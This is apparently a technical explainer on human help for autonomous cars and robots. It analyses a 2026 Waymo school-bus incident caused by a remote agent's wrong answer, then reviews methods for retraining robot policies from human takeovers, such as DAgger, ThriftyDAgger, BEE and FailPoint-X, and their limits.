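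### When the helper gives the wrong answer

The person serving as the backup can also give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car then passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, four of them before the agent answered.

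Waymo's cars can reject unsafe advice, and Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on that safeguard. The safeguard works best when the car can check the advice against information it already has, such as a cyclist's position. In this incident, the car had requested the information it needed to judge whether the advice was safe.

The car could still have treated the answer as evidence and not as certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "no", the probability is

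0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

This probability is far too high to pass a bus that may be loading children. If a second agent also says "no", and the two agents' errors are independent, the probability falls to about 0.4%. In practice, two agents looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake, so the second answer would lower the probability by less.

These cases call for different remedies:

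| Change | Power cut | Buses, fall 2025 | Bus, January 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents on duty | Shorter queue | No effect if the car doesn't ask | No effect, since an agent answered |
| Cars ask at a lower level of doubt | Longer queue | Helps only if the car has some doubt | No effect, since the car asked |
| Second opinion on risky answers | Longer queue | No effect if the car doesn't ask | Could catch the error |
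| Rule to stay stopped while the signals are active | Not relevant | Prevents the error | Helps only if the car recognizes the signals |

The recall's software fix was of the last type. With it, the cars no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus.

The fix may not have been enough. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. They may not all have the same cause, since the January 12 error involved a wrong answer from a person. News reports still put the number of violations in Austin at 19, but that count dates from November 2025 and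 omits at least the two incidents the school district reported in January.

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. In May, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,791 Waymo systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In June, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. A car that continues at speed has probably not recognized the closure, so it would not send a request for help.

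Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That period includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation.

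## Using takeovers to retrain the policy

A takeover gets the agent through one difficult situation and leaves a record of what the helper did. In the work on blind spot maps, the agent used such records only to learn when to ask for help. Developers can also add them to the policy's training data, so that the agent may no longer need help in those situations.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

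Behavior cloning is the simplest way to train a policy on a person's recorded actions. A small mistake can take the policy somewhere the person never went, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake. If a driving policy trained this way goes wrong on 0.1% of steps and never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 steps, and about 19 in a run of 200. If it always recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

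Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects data in the places the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy, and have the expert give the right action for every state it reaches.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and retrain the policy.
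4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In a racing game, a cloned policy kept falling off the track no matter how many expert laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free.

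Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy for which

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + u × T × ε + a constant

T is the length of the run, and ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states visited during training. u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right afterwards. u is small if the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behavior cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this compounding of errors in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while it learns.

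### Choosing when a person steps in

DAgger is awkward for human experts, who must give steering commands while the learner has some or all of the control. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert instead takes over when they judge that the learner is in trouble, drives without interruption and hands back control once the situation is safe. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

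Kelly and colleagues tested this on driving around parked cars. In simulation, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds. But the person has to watch constantly and react quickly.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the robot request help, based on two measures:

novelty(s) = variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies, averaged over the parts of the action

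risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task, with later success counting for less. The robot requests help if either measure is above its threshold. The risk measure covers familiar situations where the policy tends to fail, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should go over. The robot takes back control when its action is close to the person's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold.

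The supervisor sets only a budget, such as requesting a takeover on 1% of steps. The system then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it.

Hoque and colleagues tested policies trained by imitation on the ring task in simulation. The last column shows the number of actions the person took per successful training episode.

| Method | Success without help | Human actions |
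|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24% | Demonstrations only |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 44 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 35 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 8 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, but it also used more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so better timing may not fully explain its success. It more clearly saves the supervisor's attention. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions.

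### Corrections combined with reinforcement learning

A policy that imitates corrections can at best match the person who gives them. Many current methods therefore use corrections to guide reinforcement learning, which can improve on the corrections. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) left π0.5, a vision-language-action model trained by imitation, unchanged and trained a small second policy by trial and error to adjust the model's proposed actions, while a person stepped in when necessary.

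The system records both the model's proposal and the person's correction. From these pairs, it learns to predict the corrected action and how much people's corrections vary in each part of the action. It then limits

ρ = average of (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where aᵢ is one part of the adjusted action, âᵢ is the predicted correction and σᵢ is its standard deviation. Suppose corrections vary by 1 mm sideways and 10 mm vertically. A departure of 3 mm then counts as 9 sideways but only 0.09 vertically. The policy therefore has to follow people closely where they are consistent and can experiment where they are not.

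The table compares BEE with the unchanged model and with RLT, an earlier method that also learns from corrections. Both learning methods had the same amount of new data, and nobody intervened during the tests.

| Task | Unchanged model | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack package | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% |
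| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 58% | 91% |

Training with RLT at first made the robot worse at plugging in the charger, which it had already done well. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 97% on that task.

A policy can sometimes be retrained without human takeovers. The method in *Learning from Failure* (2026) generates corrections for recorded failures, using models that learned from videos of people. Average success rose from 41% to 76% after one round of 20 new robot episodes, and to 85% after a second round of 20. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a model that predicts future images raised success on four real tasks from 43% to 75%. The tasks differ between the papers, so these figures do not show which method is better.

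### Testing on the policy's own failures

After retraining, a policy can succeed more often because it avoids more errors or because it recovers from more of them. The extra training might also help even without new data. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark designed to separate these effects.

One version of π0.5 was run on ten types of household task, such as putting a book in a desk organizer, at five levels of difficulty. From its failures, 245 were selected for training and 384 for testing. An annotator marked the period in which each failure began. For each training failure, the simulator restored the exact scene at ten random moments in that period, and a person took over from there with a 3D mouse. The person made 2,823 attempts in 14 hours of active control, and 2,320 successful recoveries went into training.

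Starting after the error also fills the gap in the data that arises when a careful supervisor steps in early.

Li and colleagues then retrained the original policy in several ways, using the same number of updates each time. In the main test, each version started from the middle of the marked period in 240 test failures at the three easier levels. It had three attempts at each, with a limit of 60 seconds of robot time. The last two columns show how often each version completed the task from a normal start, across all five levels. The stricter limit was 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration.

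| Data for further training | Recovery from failures | Normal start, 60 seconds | Normal start, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Takeovers | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Takeovers and old demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Takeovers and failed runs | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

Recovery was 29 percentage points higher after training on takeovers than after more training on old demonstrations (95% confidence interval 17 to 45 points). The 154 failures from which the original policy never recovered in three attempts are the most relevant to blind spots. On these, the takeover-trained policy recovered in 47% of attempts, compared with 4% for the policy given extra training on demonstrations. Many of these failures were therefore repeatable and correctable.

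The benefit of takeovers varied widely by task. For standing two books upright on a shelf, recovery was 86% with takeovers and 13% with old demonstrations. For putting a mug and a book into a desk organizer, it was 25% with either. For moving a bottle to a rack and closing a drawer, takeovers brought no improvement.

The version in the last row used offline reinforcement learning. A second network estimated the value of recorded actions from both recoveries and failed runs, and the policy trained more often on actions with better estimates. This gave no clear improvement over imitating the recoveries (1.5 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.1). The value estimates were also flawed, since actions leading up to a failure received a higher average weight than recovery actions. A better method might still learn more from failed runs.

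The experiment used one original policy, one operator and one training run per method. The test failures came from the same tasks as the training failures, with different random starts. Li and colleagues also did not compare takeovers with new demonstrations that took the same human time. The results show that the takeover data helped, but not that takeovers are the best use of a person's time.

### Repairing one region and damaging another

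The policy retrained on takeovers recovered from failures more than twice as often as the original, but from a normal start it succeeded less than a third as often. Part of the reason is that it copied the slow movements in the takeovers, and it ran out of time on 73.5% of normal starts. The 3D mouse used for takeovers allowed only small movements, while the people who recorded the original demonstrations used virtual-reality controllers and moved faster. Li and colleagues could not tell how many of the timed-out runs were slow and how many were stuck. The takeovers also began partway through a task, so the policy may have become worse at the opening steps.

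Mixing in old demonstrations reduced the loss from 30 to 16.5 points but also lowered recovery by 6.7 points. It made little difference under the stricter time limit.

An alternative is to keep the original policy and use the retrained one only as a backup. The original ran out of time on 43% of normal starts, and the retrained policy recovered from 46% of test failures across all five levels. If a perfect alarm handed over each run heading for a timeout, and the retrained policy recovered the same share of them, overall success would rise from 44% to about 64%. Li and colleagues did not test this, and a real alarm would miss some failures and interrupt some successes.

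If the old demonstrations cause the failures, removing some of them may work better than adding takeovers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method that traces successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most, so that developers can choose which to keep.

Developers should test a retrained policy on the failures it was retrained to fix, on new cases of the same kind and on ordinary tasks. They also need to recalibrate its runtime monitor, because the retrained policy reaches different states than the old one did.

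### When the input has to change

Retraining can remove a blind spot if the observation shows how the situations differ, the policy can learn to use that difference, and the data cover enough variations. Training KataGo against known ring attacks did not meet the last condition, and the program remained vulnerable to new ones.

If an ambulance and a white van produce the same observation, new data only move the error from one to the other. Suppose a policy is trained on examples of vans, where the driver drove on, and takeovers for ambulances, where the helper pulled over. It will then pull over for both at the same rate, equal to the share of ambulances in those examples. The table uses the penalties from the first ambulance example and assumes that ambulances make up 0.5% of large white vehicles in actual use.

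| Share of training examples with an ambulance | Ambulances missed | Needless stops for vans | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.995 |

If the penalty for missing an ambulance were above 199, always pulling over would be the better policy, but it would still mistakenly pull over for every van. In DAgger's guarantee, this problem appears as an error rate ε that stays above zero after any number of training rounds.

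Recording only takeovers can make the problem worse. HG-DAgger adds an example of pulling over when the supervisor takes over for an ambulance, but it adds no example when the car correctly drives past a van, because the supervisor does nothing. Over many rounds, the policy could learn to stop for every large white vehicle.

The developers therefore have to change the input, for example by adding a microphone, a sharper camera or a memory of earlier observations. They may also need new training data, because recordings made before a microphone was added have no sound.

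People can sometimes supply information that the robot's sensors lack. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), which studies corrections in everyday language, a person could see that a robot had released an object too high because its depth estimate was wrong. The policy can learn to lower the arm further if the estimate is always off by about the same amount, but if the error varies without any visible sign, the robot needs a better depth sensor.

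A detail can also be in the camera image but not reach the part of the policy that training changes. *BEE* and *FailPoint-X* kept the image-processing part of the model fixed. Training the rest may be enough if the fixed part's activations already represent the relevant detail. In the CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the agent's activations apparently did not represent the coin. Developers would have to retrain the image-processing part of such an agent or give the part being trained direct access to the image.

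### Fewer takeovers, less data

As a policy improves, people step in less often, and the remaining failures produce little new data. In the last training round of the HG-DAgger experiment, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned because the policy was already avoiding the unsafe situations.

Suppose a robot has a common failure in 1 of 20 runs and a rare failure in 1 of 1,000. In 2,000 runs, a supervisor who catches every failure would record about 100 takeovers for the common one and two for the rare one. After retraining removes the common failure, the next 2,000 runs would produce only about two takeovers. Collecting 50 examples of the rare failure would take about 50,000 runs, and probably more in practice, because people miss more problems when they are rare.

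A simulator can reduce this number. With ten takeovers from each failure, as in *FailPoint-X*, the developers would need only five failures, or about 5,000 runs. But ten takeovers from the same failure begin in nearly the same scene, so they vary less than takeovers from ten separate failures. Developers can also search the simulator for more examples of a failure they already know.

ThriftyDAgger has a fixed budget for help requests and adapts its thresholds to the states the policy visits, so it keeps requesting help even as the policy improves. It requests help in states with high novelty or risk scores, so a failure that scores low on both gets no correction. To find such failures, a person would also have to review some runs chosen at random.
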